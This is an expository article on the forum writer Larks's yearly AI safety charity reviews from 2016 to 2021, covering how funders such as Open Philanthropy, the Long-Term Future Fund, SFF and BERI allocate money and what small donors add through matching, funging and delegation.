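# Larks on Grantmakers and Individual Donors in AI Safety Funding

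## Larks, the annual reviews and the funders they discussed

Larks is the forum name of an investment professional who published a long review of the year's AI safety research, and of the charities producing it, every December from 2016 to 2021. AI safety here means work to stop advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Most also appeared on LessWrong, a related forum with a long-standing interest in AI.

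Larks wrote to help donors choose where to give. In practice these were individual or small donors, who give their own money in amounts too small to decide whether an organisation survives. They share the field with grantmakers, which are organisations or teams that give away other people's money (Larks also calls them "capital allocators"). The reviews therefore came to include ongoing commentary on what the big funders did well and badly, and on what a small donor could still add. Over the six years, Larks moved from picking charities directly to giving through a grantmaker.

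Larks's background was in institutional investment. In 2018 they apologised for overlooking some work, citing procrastination, a computer game and a new job at a hedge fund as excuses. Earlier, they had been a summer fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then known as SIAI, a Berkeley group that does mathematical research on the foundations of safe AI. They had volunteered briefly for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and had once applied for a job at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre studying threats to humanity's survival. They had also donated to MIRI for many years.

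### A securities analyst's method

In 2016, Larks found that donors lacked comparisons between AI safety organizations. Open Philanthropy, already a major funder, had reviewed MIRI and given it $500,000 without comparing it with any other recipient. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, had publicly explained why he was donating to MIRI. Larks pointed out that he could not properly donate to FHI because he worked there, so other donors could learn very little from his choice about which of the two was better. The *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* compared the organizations directly, and one early commenter replied that they had been debating exactly this problem.

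Larks said the reviews were modelled on GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities for donors, and on securities analysts, who read what companies publish and tell investors what the shares seem to be worth. The procedure changed little over six years. Larks read the papers each organisation had produced from December to the following November, judged how much they contributed, and compared that with what the organisation had spent. Part of the judgement was replaceability, meaning whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written the paper anyway.

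In the 2017 review, Larks considered organizations' budgets when judging their work. MIRI spent roughly $1.9m that year, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a tiny group working on several kinds of disaster, spent about $117,000. Larks thought MIRI's work was basically irreplaceable if its view of the problem was right. GCRI's work seemed more conventional, but Larks gave it credit for producing a lot with about a sixteenth of the money.

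Nobody can measure how much an AI safety paper has changed the odds of disaster, whereas GiveWell can estimate extra years of life and an investor can count profits. Larks acknowledged this problem and wrote more than once of having failed to reduce charity selection to a science.

A second difficulty is that output divided by budget gives an average, while a donor wants to know what the next dollar will buy. Larks judged this mainly by reserves, dividing an organisation's cash and pledged grants by its planned budget for the coming year. The result is its runway, the time it can operate on the money it already has. A shorter runway makes the case for giving now more urgent. In 2019, for example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, had about $4.65m and planned to spend $2.15m, enough for 2.2 years. MIRI had $9.35m and planned to spend $6.8m, a runway of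 1.4 years. Larks called the figures only suggestive, because organisations differed in how much they would share.

Larks thought donors should not share charities' preference for long runways, because money held in reserve isn't being spent on research, and a charity with large reserves has less need to convince anyone that its work is worth funding. In 2018 Larks discounted appeals from charities that wanted more than a year of reserves; from 2019 the limit was about 18 months. Larks also considered how charities might respond to this pressure. If donors insist on smaller reserves than a cautious charity wants, the charity may cut its activity to make the money last. Donors then conclude that a smaller charity needs smaller reserves, and the cycle repeats until the money has gone to groups that turn it into research faster. Larks regarded this as a good result. The argument seems to fit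 some organisations badly, though. Larks noted that same year that FHI had to have the money for a researcher's entire contract up front, and a group under such a rule will appear to hold too much in reserve even if it is keen to spend.

Larks worked mostly from public information and asked a few simple questions by email. They compared this to active fund management, where the analyst hopes to combine many individually well-known facts into something new. They argued that relying on inside information always favors the people one is close to socially, and that readers can check public facts for themselves. However, a lot of discussion in this field takes place in private documents, most of which Larks could not see.

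Larks judged organisations by their track record out of the same caution, even though this is hard on new ones. Larks thought new charities should raise money as start-ups do, first from people who know them well and from the general public only once they have results to show. Larks assessed organisations rather than individual researchers partly to keep the organisations accountable and partly because a small donor can rarely fund a researcher directly.

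Counting papers also misses work other than research. In 2016 Larks tried to assess the Future of Life Institute, which was distributing $10m from Elon Musk, by the research it had funded. After reading more than 26 of the papers, Larks decided this was the wrong test because the institute's real work was building consensus among AI researchers. They could not tell how much of the change in opinion to credit to the institute. In general Larks gave little weight to outreach, because it is hard to measure and because they expected progress to come from persuading AI researchers with good technical work. A donor who expects more from public campaigning or legislation would have to adjust for this throughout the reviews.

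The reviews also became more work. Larks sent drafts to six organisations in 2016 and to at least 22 in 2021. By then, Larks complained of spending more time collecting scattered information and less time analysing it, and advertised for a research assistant.

### The hidden conclusion

Every review ends with the author's own donation decision, written in rot13. This cipher moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "LTFF" becomes "YGSS". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the cipher again restores the original. Many websites can decode it, so it only keeps readers from seeing the decision by accident.

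Larks wanted readers to reach their own conclusions first, and by 2019 was strongly recommending it. The stated aim was to promote "a lively intellect and independent decision-making". A forum announcement praised the *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* partly for hiding its conclusion. Independent judgment also matters in practice, because a few hundred donors who copy one reviewer's conclusion add only one opinion to the field. It is unclear how many readers stopped to think before decoding the conclusion.

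### The funders in 2021

Larks repeatedly mentions four organisations when discussing where the field's money came from. The figures below are Larks's own estimates for 2021.

**Open Philanthropy**, since renamed Coefficient Giving, advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on giving away a fortune that Larks put at over $15bn. It was the largest AI safety funder in the years of the reviews. Larks estimated that it spent about $68.5m on AI in 2021, roughly a fifth of its total giving, and that $47m of the AI money went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

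The Centre for Effective Altruism set up the **Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)** in 2017 as one of four funds that pool donations and let specialists choose the grants. It supports projects on long-term risks, including many small projects about AI. In 2021 it granted about $4.96m, and Larks counted around two thirds of this as relevant to AI.

**The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)** started in 2019 and gets most of its money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. It combines the judgements of several evaluators to allocate grants. Its two rounds in 2021 totalled about $19.4m, including about $13.8m for AI.

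**The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI)** helps university research groups do things that university rules make awkward, such as hiring engineers and assistants. It made its own grants until 2019 and provided SFF's first $2m. It spent about $2.3m in 2021.

Without the CSET money, Open Philanthropy's total drops to $21.5m, not far above the $19m that Larks estimated for the whole of 2020, so one very large commitment accounts for most of the apparent increase. Adding the SFF and LTFF totals together may count some money twice, because SFF's largest grant of 2021, $2.1m, went to the LTFF. Open Philanthropy also paid the LTFF's managers if they chose to take a salary. Few of the funders on this list seem to have been wholly independent of the others.

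### What a small gift adds

A few ideas that appear in all the reviews help in judging whether a small gift does any good next to funders of this size. A hypothetical example shows how they fit together.

Suppose a research group could make good use of $500,000 next year and has raised $400,000. Its *room for more funding* is the remaining $100,000. A donor who gives $1,000 now pays for research that would otherwise not happen.

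Now suppose a large grantmaker gives the full $100,000 first. The group has nothing useful left to spend the donor's $1,000 on, so the money sits in the bank. This is *crowding out*, where a large funder's money means that a small gift adds little or nothing.

Or suppose the grantmaker has decided to wait until the end of the year and cover whatever is still missing. The donor gives $1,000, so the grantmaker gives $99,000 instead of $100,000, and the group ends up with the same budget it would have had without the donation. The spare $1,000 goes to the grantmaker's next project. People in the field call this *funging*, from "fungible". In effect, the grantmaker has decided where the donor's gift goes. A donor who likes the grantmaker's other projects may not mind, but one who chose the research group because they disagree with the grantmaker has unknowingly funded the grantmaker's priorities.

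Funging can also happen inside a single charity. BERI lets donors restrict a gift to one of the university groups it works with, but it could then spend that much less of its general money on the same group. Larks guessed in 2021 that for small donors this funging "might be ~100%". Larks had raised a similar worry in 2016 about the Global Priorities Project, a small policy team that the Centre for Effective Altruism had absorbed. The Centre used to divide its unrestricted donations in proportion to the restricted ones, which partly protected a donor's choice. After the Centre dropped that rule, Larks could not see how a donor could be sure that a restricted gift would leave the team with more money.

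Crowding out is usually easier to spot than funging, because a donor can see a long runway in an organization's accounts. To detect funging, a donor has to know what another donor would have done with their own money, which an outsider working from public documents mostly has to guess.

### Conflicts of interest

Larks began with strict views on conflicts of interest. They called the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI "painful to read" because they thought analysts and the people they analyse should not be sharing a house or dating coworkers. At first, Larks had few conflicts of their own to declare. In 2017 and 2018 they reported no romantic ties to the organisations and no financial ties beyond being a donor. They did have friends at many of them. In 2018 they suggested that readers worried about bias give extra weight to the organisations where Larks had no friends, but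 admitted that they also knew least about those organisations.

Larks's list of conflicts of interest then grew. In 2019 Larks reported conflicts with both SFF and Open Philanthropy and declined to evaluate either. In 2020 they disclosed that their wife had done contract work for Open Philanthropy, but still commented on its grants. By 2021 they had a large number of conflicts, some of which they could not name because of another ethical obligation, and they told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review. Larks began that year's rot13 passage by warning that it was not a "recommendation", only a statement of where they were giving.

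The grant totals in the 2021 review are fairly safe to rely on, because Open Philanthropy and SFF publish their grants and anyone can add them up. Its opinions are harder to rely on. For instance, Larks estimated that 75% of SFF's money that year went to things they would have funded themselves, and a reader cannot tell whether an undisclosed conflict raised that estimate, lowered it or had no effect.

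## 2016 to 2018: choosing charities directly, and doubts about dependence on a few funders

Larks's first review, in December 2016, criticized the assessment of MIRI that Open Philanthropy had published that year. Apart from the missing comparison and the conflicts of interest, Larks found the verdict equivocal. Open Philanthropy made many criticisms but still gave $500,000, which was less than it could have given but, as Larks noted, rather more than the default of zero. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the public write-up of a later grant, its staff had strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda in 2016, found the technical quality hard to judge, and worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than they intended.

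Larks also disagreed with Open Philanthropy about which evidence to look at. Open Philanthropy had wanted to focus on papers by MIRI's recent hires, since new donations would presumably pay for more people like them. Larks replied, as a stock analyst would, that companies sometimes "buy growth" to hide trouble in their main business, and that a charity can do something similar. Its new hires may all be productive while the founders and earlier staff slow down, and someone who reads only the new hires' papers will miss the slowdown. Larks thought this explained why several effective altruist organisations had grown faster than their output. A donor probably needs both kinds of evidence, because the new hires' papers show what extra money buys and the organisation's total output shows whether it is in decline.

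Larks chose mainly between MIRI and FHI for their own donation. They were more confident that FHI's work would be useful, because it addressed the problem more directly and because AI might well arrive by a route that made MIRI's plans irrelevant. But they thought MIRI's work would be harder to replace. Larks gave to both, giving somewhat more to MIRI, and made a smaller donation to GCRI.

Part of the case for MIRI was *Logical Induction*, a paper about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* sets up an imaginary market in such statements and requires prices that traders cannot exploit very much. Many other desirable properties follow from that one requirement. Larks called the paper very impressive. Ten months later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, largely because a machine learning researcher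 it trusted had reviewed the same work very favourably. Larks, an outsider reading public papers, had reached a favourable view well before the field's largest funder did. This is only one case, though, and Open Philanthropy added that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research.

### Start-ups and public companies

From 2017 on, Larks drew a general rule about who should fund whom from the comparison between new charities and start-ups. As an organisation matures and builds up evidence that strangers can check, it can move from donors who know it closely to "larger pools of less expert money". A start-up's last step is to become a public company. By then it has published accounts and a history, so anyone can buy its shares.

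For an ordinary donor this mostly means waiting, as Larks did with CHAI. When Larks first looked at it in 2016, CHAI had just launched with over $5m from large funders, and the papers on its website all seemed to predate its founding. Larks wished it luck and moved on, reasoning that if CHAI could not produce a substantial amount of research with $5m, a bit more money was unlikely to help, except where $6m would be enough to gather a critical mass of talented people and $5.9m would not. In 2017 Larks liked the papers, but CHAI was not looking for money. In 2018 Larks reviewed it in detail for the first time, was impressed, and donated.

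Larks thought it right that new groups were at a disadvantage. In 2018 they passed over two young research groups, the Median Group and Convergence Analysis, as too new to evaluate. This approach is hardest on newcomers whose founders don't know anyone with money. It is also in some tension with Larks's distrust of inside information, because if only insiders fund new groups, they use inside information to decide which groups last long enough to have a record.

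The comparison with start-ups has another weakness. An early investor who backs a good company can get rich, which covers the losses on failed companies and attracts more early investors. Early donors get no comparable reward, so there may be too few of them, and much of the early funding is left to professional grantmakers.

In 2017 Larks thought the most important of these was probably Nick Beckstead, who managed the LTFF and was also an officer at Open Philanthropy, where he investigated that year's grant to MIRI. A donor who gave to the LTFF as a counterweight to Open Philanthropy would have been giving the money to someone who already helped make Open Philanthropy's decisions. Larks wrote that Beckstead was probably much better informed than they were, but that the field's vitality should not depend on a single person, "even if that person is awesome".

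This argument holds even if Beckstead was nearly always right. Suppose one person controls all the money, looks at twenty good research groups and funds eighteen. The other two close. A second donor with less expertise but a different perspective might save one of them, but will also fund some groups that should have closed. Whether this is better overall depends on how bad a wasted grant is compared with a missed one, and on whether the second donor thinks independently.

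Larks again chose charities themselves that year. They made significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, a small group that studies questions such as when human-level AI might arrive. FHI had asked to be left out of the comparison, which disappointed Larks because it would have been a strong candidate.

### Paying for half of a charity's budget

Larks donated to MIRI in 2017 after Open Philanthropy had awarded it $3.75m over three years that October, or $1.25m a year. The annual amount was about two thirds of the roughly $1.9m that MIRI spent in 2017, although Open Philanthropy described its aim as supporting about half of MIRI's budget.

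The difference comes from MIRI's plans to grow. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that the $1.25m was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020, which implies an annual budget of $2.5m. Open Philanthropy made the increase conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. It was also open to giving more later if MIRI could use the money well and found enough outside support to keep Open Philanthropy's share at half or less.

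Some charities argued that this kind of arrangement matched outside donations one for one. That depends on how the large funder reacts to other people's gifts. Suppose a research group could make good use of $1,000,000 next year. Outside donors have given it $300,000 so far, and another is considering giving $1,000.

| How the large funder decides | Its grant without the gift | Its grant with the gift | The group's total budget | What the $1,000 adds to the group |
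|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches outside gifts, up to $500,000 | $300,000 | $301,000 | Rises from $600,000 to $602,000 | $2,000 |
| Gives a fixed $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Rises from $800,000 to $801,000 | $1,000 |
| Fills whatever gap is left | $700,000 | $699,000 | Stays at $1,000,000 | Nothing |

The table shows only the money the group receives. A matching funder takes its extra $1,000 from something else, and a funder that fills gaps has $1,000 left to spend elsewhere (the funging described earlier). To include these effects, let *v* be the good that a dollar does at the research group and *w* the good it does in the funder's next-best use. Each dollar from the outside donor is then worth 2*v* − *w* under matching, *v* with a fixed grant, and *w* when the funder fills the gap.

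If *v* and *w* are equal, the gift is worth the same under all three policies, so the donor has no reason to care which one the funder follows. If the donor thinks the group is three times as good as the funder's alternatives, so that *v* is 3 and *w* is 1, the gift is worth 5 under matching, 3 with a fixed grant and 1 with gap-filling. So the funder's policy matters most to donors who disagree with the funder, and those donors also have the most reason to choose for themselves.

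MIRI's grant fits partly into more than one row. Over the three years it looked most like a fixed sum, since the $1.25m a year did not change with each small gift. The condition about outside money and the prospect of an increase added an element of matching over a longer period. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years. If both grants were spread evenly, they came to about $2.6m for 2019, a little over half of the $4.8m MIRI planned to spend. Open Philanthropy's support had grown along with MIRI's budget, but an individual donor could hardly work out how much of the growth their own gift had caused. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, thought that outside gifts had some multiplier, though less than one-for-one. He also said that Open Philanthropy often paid for more than half of an organisation's budget, though this made it nervous.

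Larks considered the matching argument in 2017 and saw "game-theoretic problems" with it, but did not explain them. The obvious one is that a funder who values MIRI's work will be tempted to cover any shortfall. Donors who expect this can keep their money, which turns the match into gap-filling. A funder can prevent this only by actually being willing to leave good work unfunded, or by keeping donors unsure of what it will do.

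By 2018 Larks objected outright to Open Philanthropy's practice, which they thought was basically the same thing as a matching scheme tied to one charity. They considered such schemes somewhat dishonest, though they had once provided the money for one. At best, they wrote, the practice forced outside donors to step in, so the charity had to spend money on fundraising and the donors had to spend time researching the charity. At worst, valuable projects went without funding. Larks did not object to matches that donors could direct to any charity, and urged readers to use them. They repeated their objection to Open Philanthropy's practice in 2020, but the passage on donation matching in the 2021 review does not include it.

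Open Philanthropy had reasons for holding back. It said it typically avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding because the total would then be "fragile", meaning too dependent on one source. MIRI described the practice as a way to help funders coordinate and keep charities independent. Another reason was that if a large funder always fills the whole gap, other donors learn to leave the funding to them. GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, wrote in a blog post about its early budget that it had to consider the incentives it was creating for other donors, and that this would often mean not filling a gap completely.

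Open Philanthropy had no fixed rule about leaving space for other donors. In December 2015 it had written that in many cases it found a gap and recommended filling all of it with a single grant. One of its staff later explained, in a discussion of a charity outside AI, that they weighed the pros and cons of leaving space case by case and generally filled the gaps they considered important. If that was also true in AI safety, good projects went unfunded less often than Larks feared.

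Larks's objection is also hard to reconcile with their remark about Beckstead. If Open Philanthropy had paid MIRI's whole budget, it would have saved the costs of fundraising and donors' research, but MIRI's survival would have depended on a single funder. The objection seems most convincing when outside donors know nothing that the funder doesn't, because their research repeats work the funder has already done. It is less convincing for MIRI. Open Philanthropy remained doubtful about MIRI's research, and Larks thought more highly of it, so it seems reasonable for donors like Larks to have paid for part of it.

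Another possible answer, proposed by a critic in *givewell and partial funding*, was for Open Philanthropy to find people and small institutions whose judgement it respected and let them give its money away as they saw fit. The critic argued that if returns diminish at Open Philanthropy's size, its last dollar does less good than the last dollar of a smaller donor with similar judgement.

### 2018: new grantmakers, and no donation to MIRI

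Open Philanthropy did something like this when it gave $5m to the researcher Carl Shulman to regrant. Larks approved, citing Shulman's intellect and expertise, and expected some of the money to reach useful AI safety work. The grant added one more person to those choosing what to fund, so the field depended a little less on the judgement of Open Philanthropy's own staff, though just as much on its money.

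Larks was less pleased with how little Open Philanthropy explained its grants. In 2018 it awarded FHI $13.4m over three years, and Larks found the public write-up even less detailed than the previous year's and unlikely to help other donors. Larks also suspected that many funders were biased towards the San Francisco Bay Area, and had a mild preference for groups elsewhere.

The LTFF's more basic problem was that it hardly made any grants. By the end of 2017 it had made one smallish grant related to AI safety and kept the other 96% of its money. After forum members Henry Stanley and Evan Gaensbauer criticised it in 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism replaced the management and promised regular grants. Larks doubted that this would solve the underlying problem, because the old management had presumably come across plenty of possible grants in its normal work, and would have made them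 if the fund really had a lower bar than Open Philanthropy. But Larks allowed that a larger team might find more ideas uncontroversial enough to fund.

A commenter pointed out that, as far as they knew, the new managers did not have another large source of money that was easier to use. This probably matters a great deal. Beckstead could take a promising project to Open Philanthropy, so the LTFF was little used, but managers without that alternative would have to use the fund. Larks replied that it was a good point, and two years later was giving through the LTFF.

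In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, and Larks found that it had published essentially nothing that year. They called this very awkward. Some safety research might be dangerous to publish, for instance because it also helps people build more powerful AI, and Larks did not want donors to pressure researchers into revealing it. But a group that publishes nothing may also have failed to produce anything, may enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets, or may even be hiding something bad. Donors who fund secret research on trust have no way to screen out dishonest groups.

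Larks considered three ways around this. Donors could rely on the researchers' characters, but only if the researchers were impeccably moral people whose moral code the donors understood, and Larks did not think this was true of MIRI or many other organisations. Staff might leak evidence of wrongdoing without revealing the dangerous ideas. Finally, large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks was not aware of MIRI doing this, but noted that it might be doing so in secret.

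Under the start-up rule, MIRI had gone from being like a public company back to being like a private one. People who knew its work closely might still have good reasons to fund it, but outsiders who judged charities by their papers no longer had anything to judge. Larks had given to MIRI for many years but wrote that they could not do so in good faith in 2018. The decision was easier because MIRI had about a year and a half of reserves and a larger budget than any other group in the review, except perhaps FHI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI an extra $2.65m about two months later. A grant like that would reassure small donors only if they knew that someone at Open Philanthropy had read the unpublished research.

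In 2018 Larks gave to CHAI and again to GCRI. GCRI had spent only about $140,000 that year and wanted to grow by making its part-time researchers full-time. Larks thought this was much less risky than AI Impacts' plan to hire new people, which AI Impacts seemed to have enough money to try anyway. Larks praised the safety research at DeepMind, which Google owns, and at OpenAI, but did not think a relatively small individual donor could meaningfully support either. A large funder could get more for its money, as Open Philanthropy did when it funded OpenAI in 2017 and received a seat on the board.

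The Future of Life Institute gave out another $2m in 2018. Larks thought these grants were better on average than its earlier ones, but still preferred to evaluate charities directly "rather than outsourcing this decision". The LTFF had barely started to make regular grants at the time, so there were fewer good alternatives to choosing directly than there would be later.

Larks announced a plan to pay individual researchers after they had done useful work. Larks disliked that people were either employed or not, and that donors paid in advance for uncertain results. Researchers would not fill in an application form, and would only need to have produced something good. This would save time for everyone except Larks. They compared the idea to impact certificates, a proposal to let people who have done some good sell the credit for it to a later funder.

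Paying for research after it is finished suits a donor who trusts completed papers more than promises. It also rewards early work, somewhat as a successful start-up rewards its early investors. But it moves the risk to the researcher, who has to pay rent while working and can't know whether anyone will like the result. A payment from Larks might be a welcome encouragement to someone with savings or another job, but someone who needed a salary first would still have to find an employer or a grantmaker.

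## 2019 to 2021: giving through the Long-Term Future Fund, and on what conditions

In December 2019, Larks planned to give some money to the LTFF, though a year earlier they had preferred not to outsource the decision. In the decoded passage, Larks called this "a major difference from previous years". They also planned to give directly to CHAI, GCRI and Ought, a group testing whether people and machines can answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones.

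Larks chose CHAI despite its long runway because there were few other ways for a donor to pay for technical safety research. GCRI had meant 2019 to be its year of growth, but its output fell. Larks gave anyway, in case the drop was due to bad timing, but wanted to see more output the next year. MIRI again got nothing because it was still keeping its research private. Larks considered FHI's work among the best but doubted it needed the money.

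In 2020 Larks planned a significant donation to CHAI, a second one to the LTFF and probably one to BERI. They liked how BERI helped university researchers while keeping them focused on safety, which a direct grant to a university might not do. But BERI was something of a one-man operation, and Larks knew very little about the man now running it.

In 2021 Larks chose only the LTFF and wrote that BERI would probably have come second. Many of the groups doing the best research were companies or already had the money for their plans. Others disclosed too little for Larks to judge them. FHI, for example, could not share its finances because Oxford had temporarily banned it from fundraising, for reasons Larks did not know.

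Larks went from three direct gifts to none in two years, seemingly more by ruling out options than through a change of view. Open Philanthropy seems to have had the same trouble finding uses for small gifts. Larks noted that none of its 2020 suggestions for individual donors concerned AI or existential risk.

### What the fund could reach

Larks had earlier criticised the LTFF for making few grants, mostly to large organisations that any donor could find. In 2019 the fund had four managers, all unpaid as far as Larks knew, and was supporting a much wider range of projects. One manager, Oliver Habryka, published long explanations of the grants, and Larks admired this openness.

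The main argument for the fund was that it could find and support people whom small donors could not. A small donor can read MIRI's papers and donate to it, but is unlikely to hear about a graduate student who needs a year's salary, and has no practical way to assess or pay one. In 2019 Larks wanted more grants for PhD students but knew of few ways for individuals to make them. The LTFF's largest grant of 2020 was $150,000 for AI safety researcher Richard Ngo's PhD, and in 2021 it gave two other PhD students $250,000 each.

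Larks estimated that 85% of the fund's 2021 dollars went to grants they would have made themselves, and found none that seemed significantly harmful. Even if the other 15% did no good, a dollar given through the fund would beat the best direct gift if the grants Larks approved of did at least 18% more good per dollar than that gift (1 divided by 0.85 is about 1.18). Larks counted 66% of the money as relevant to AI, so for a donor who cares only about AI, those grants would have to do about 52% more good per dollar, even if all of them were good. Neither threshold looks very high if the direct options are already well funded. But Larks's percentages were informal, and their approval of a grant is weaker evidence than knowing that it worked.

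Larks also saw some evidence of what additional donations would fund, which is what a donor needs to know. The LTFF showed them the applications it had narrowly rejected in its May 2021 round, and Larks would have been happy to fund some of these. This suggests that the fund had room for more funding.

Larks formed a favourable view of the fund's early grants from a retrospective by the researcher Nuño Sempere, which covered the 2018 and 2019 rounds. They also cited John Wentworth, an independent researcher, who credited the LTFF with making independent safety research a viable occupation. The retrospective is less useful as a guide to the 2021 fund, because only one of the four managers Larks had listed in 2019, Habryka, was still a manager. Larks had worried about staff changes in 2020 and expected more of them.

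In a small survey in 2021, Larks asked each organisation they contacted which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The LTFF was the clear favourite, and the distant second was general advice to fund something that seemed underfunded.

Larks called this a significant point in the fund's favour, with several caveats. Some organisations would not name anyone, and Larks thought it would have been better to promise them that only combined results would be published. Those with closer social ties to Larks were probably more likely to answer. The question also favoured well-known groups at the centre of the community. Some respondents may have hoped for LTFF grants themselves, but Larks thought most answers were honest because each respondent could expect so little of any extra money given to the fund. Larks did not publish the number of votes. The LTFF may also have been the diplomatic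 choice, since a charity that names a fund doesn't have to pick between its rivals. The result is still informative, because people inside the field know things about it that Larks, working from public papers, did not.

### Did Larks change their mind?

Larks declined to outsource their decision to the Future of Life Institute in 2018, but outsourced all of it to the LTFF in 2021. The two decisions are easier to reconcile under Larks's start-up rule, which left new projects to people who knew them well. A donor who follows the rule and knows nobody in the field can't fund anything new alone. Through the LTFF, such donors could pool their money with people who did know the applicants, much as a pension scheme might invest in start-ups through a venture capital firm. They then had to judge only the fund, which by 2019 had a public record of its grants and the reasons for them.

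Larks did not think delegating made the problem easy, because donors would still have to evaluate the organisations that evaluate organisations. They jokingly called this problem "dramatically simpler". In 2019 they also mentioned a map by the researcher Issa Rice, in which money passed through chains of funders up to six links long. Larks thought that too many intermediaries could reduce donors' control, but considered this only a weak argument against delegating.

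The start-up rule explains the 2019 gift better than the 2021 one. The rule depends on outsiders being able to check the fund's record, and by 2021 the public record was well out of date.

### The "tax" on donors who can judge for themselves

Larks's argument for the LTFF applied only to projects that donors could not reach. Larks regarded its grants to large organisations as a mild "tax" on donors, to the extent that the managers chose organisations the donors would not have picked. In 2019 the managers recommended that over a quarter of the money go to large organisations. In September 2020 they wrote that they wanted to continue focusing on individuals and small projects, but the large organisations' share for the year rose to over a third, which disappointed Larks.

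In 2020 the fund gave MIRI $100,000 of the roughly $1.5m it granted. If a donor's $1,000 was spread in the same proportions, about $67 of it went to MIRI. Larks had refused to fund MIRI directly since 2018, so giving through the fund meant supporting an organization they would not have chosen themselves. But the fund's choices sometimes matched theirs. In 2021 it gave $250,000 to BERI, Larks's second choice that year.

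A commenter on the 2020 review disagreed, writing that a grant to an established organisation would not feel like a tax if the fund's managers thought it the best use of the money. The commenter noted that the managers themselves seemed to agree that small projects were their comparative advantage, but was satisfied as long as a meaningful fraction of the money went to projects the commenter would never have heard of.

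Both positions are reasonable for different donors. Larks read the large organisations' papers every year and did not want to delegate the judgement of them. A donor who has not read the papers loses nothing by letting the fund's managers choose among the large organisations too, provided the managers choose better than the donor would. Larks preferred that the fund exclude any organisation big enough to run its own fundraising campaign, which would suit donors like Larks but leave those who had not read the papers with more work.

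### Grants that donors could not see

In 2020, the LTFF made a grant to an anonymous PhD student, worth roughly 3% of the year's total. Larks was fairly confident that it was a decent grant, since the fund had described the grant's purpose, reported no conflicts of interest and brought in an extra outside reviewer. Larks was more worried about the precedent, because donors can't object to a grant when they don't know who received it.

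In November 2021, abergal and Jonas_ (2021) announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that any applicant to the LTFF or its three sister funds could choose not to have a public report. Opting out would very rarely affect the decision for an individual or a new organisation, but it might slightly lower an established organisation's chance of a grant. If the managers were uncomfortable making a private grant with the funds' money, they might ask to pass the application to private donors or other large funders.

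Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and posts as abergal, said several people had not applied because of the public reports. Some might fear for their job prospects, or might not want it widely known that they had asked for money for mental health support. She wanted the LTFF to become the default funder for individuals and new organisations, and thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

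A donor, DevonFritz, doubted that mental health grants were the best way to improve the long-term future, and pointed out that under the new policy donors might never learn that the fund was making such grants. He proposed publishing totals for each type of grant without names. Bergal liked the idea but wanted applicants to be able to opt out of even a broad category. The proposal would also have addressed much of Larks's concern, since donors can judge a fund's priorities from totals, but they would still have needed names to check for favouritism.

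Another commenter later asked for a way to restrict a gift to publicly reported grants. Someone replying on behalf of the funds in the longer discussion of *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* predicted that other donors' money would "fully" funge such gifts. Private grants were few and a small proportion of donors gave most of the money, so the managers could pay for the private grants from unrestricted gifts. The restriction would probably not have changed which grants were made.

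Larks was more troubled by the apparent neglect of the LTFF's website. On 20 December 2021 it listed no grant round later than April, although there had been two since. Its running total of payouts was about eight months out of date and left out about 55 grants and $3.5m. The missing grants made up around 70% of Larks's estimate for the year. The site also omitted several temporary managers. Larks had excused earlier mistakes because volunteers ran the fund, but managers could now be paid, and the fund had promised better disclosure. Larks concluded that donors had much less accurate information than in previous years.

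The fund didn't publish its July 2021 grants until January 2022, or its December 2021 grants until August 2022. So in December 2021, readers of Larks's review had no public list to check the 85% figure against.

### Why Larks gave anyway

Larks gave the fund their whole donation that year because it had privately shared adequate information with them, and because they thought its support for individual researchers was extremely valuable. They wanted the LTFF to be "over-funded", so that skilled people could count on its grants for an entire career. Larks is usually suspicious of large reserves, but independent researchers depend on their next grant and may take another job if it looks uncertain, whereas an organisation with plenty of money can keep paying its staff through a bad year.

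Larks's use of private information is harder to reconcile with their preference for public facts. They relied on drafts and rejected applications that most donors never saw, and they knew two of the LTFF's four managers reasonably well. They had refused to give to MIRI on trust, but the LTFF, unlike MIRI, showed them its work.

A donor without this access could trust the managers or Larks's assurance that the private material was adequate, but Larks's undisclosed conflicts of interest weakened that assurance. A cautious donor could have asked the fund for the same drafts, or waited a few months for the reports before giving. When a donor raised similar worries in April 2022, the new head of EA Funds replied that the funds were mostly for people "happy to lean on the judgment of our fund managers". That was a fair description, but another commenter noticed that Giving What We Can was recommending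 the same funds for "most people", who would not know enough about the managers to trust or distrust them. When Bergal stepped down in 2023, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight into the fund's current operations".

### Betting on individuals, and on Berkeley

Larks thought many grantmakers held a "Great Man theory of investment", in which their main task was to find someone very clever who understood the problem and give them money. Larks feared that this approach over-funded good talkers and the funders' own friends, and Larks gave more weight to what people had already produced. Their opposition softened a little, from seeing "some merit" in the theory in 2019 to "a lot of merit" from 2020. As a concession to it, they began asking organisations about important arrivals and departures, and found them much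 keener to mention arrivals than departures.

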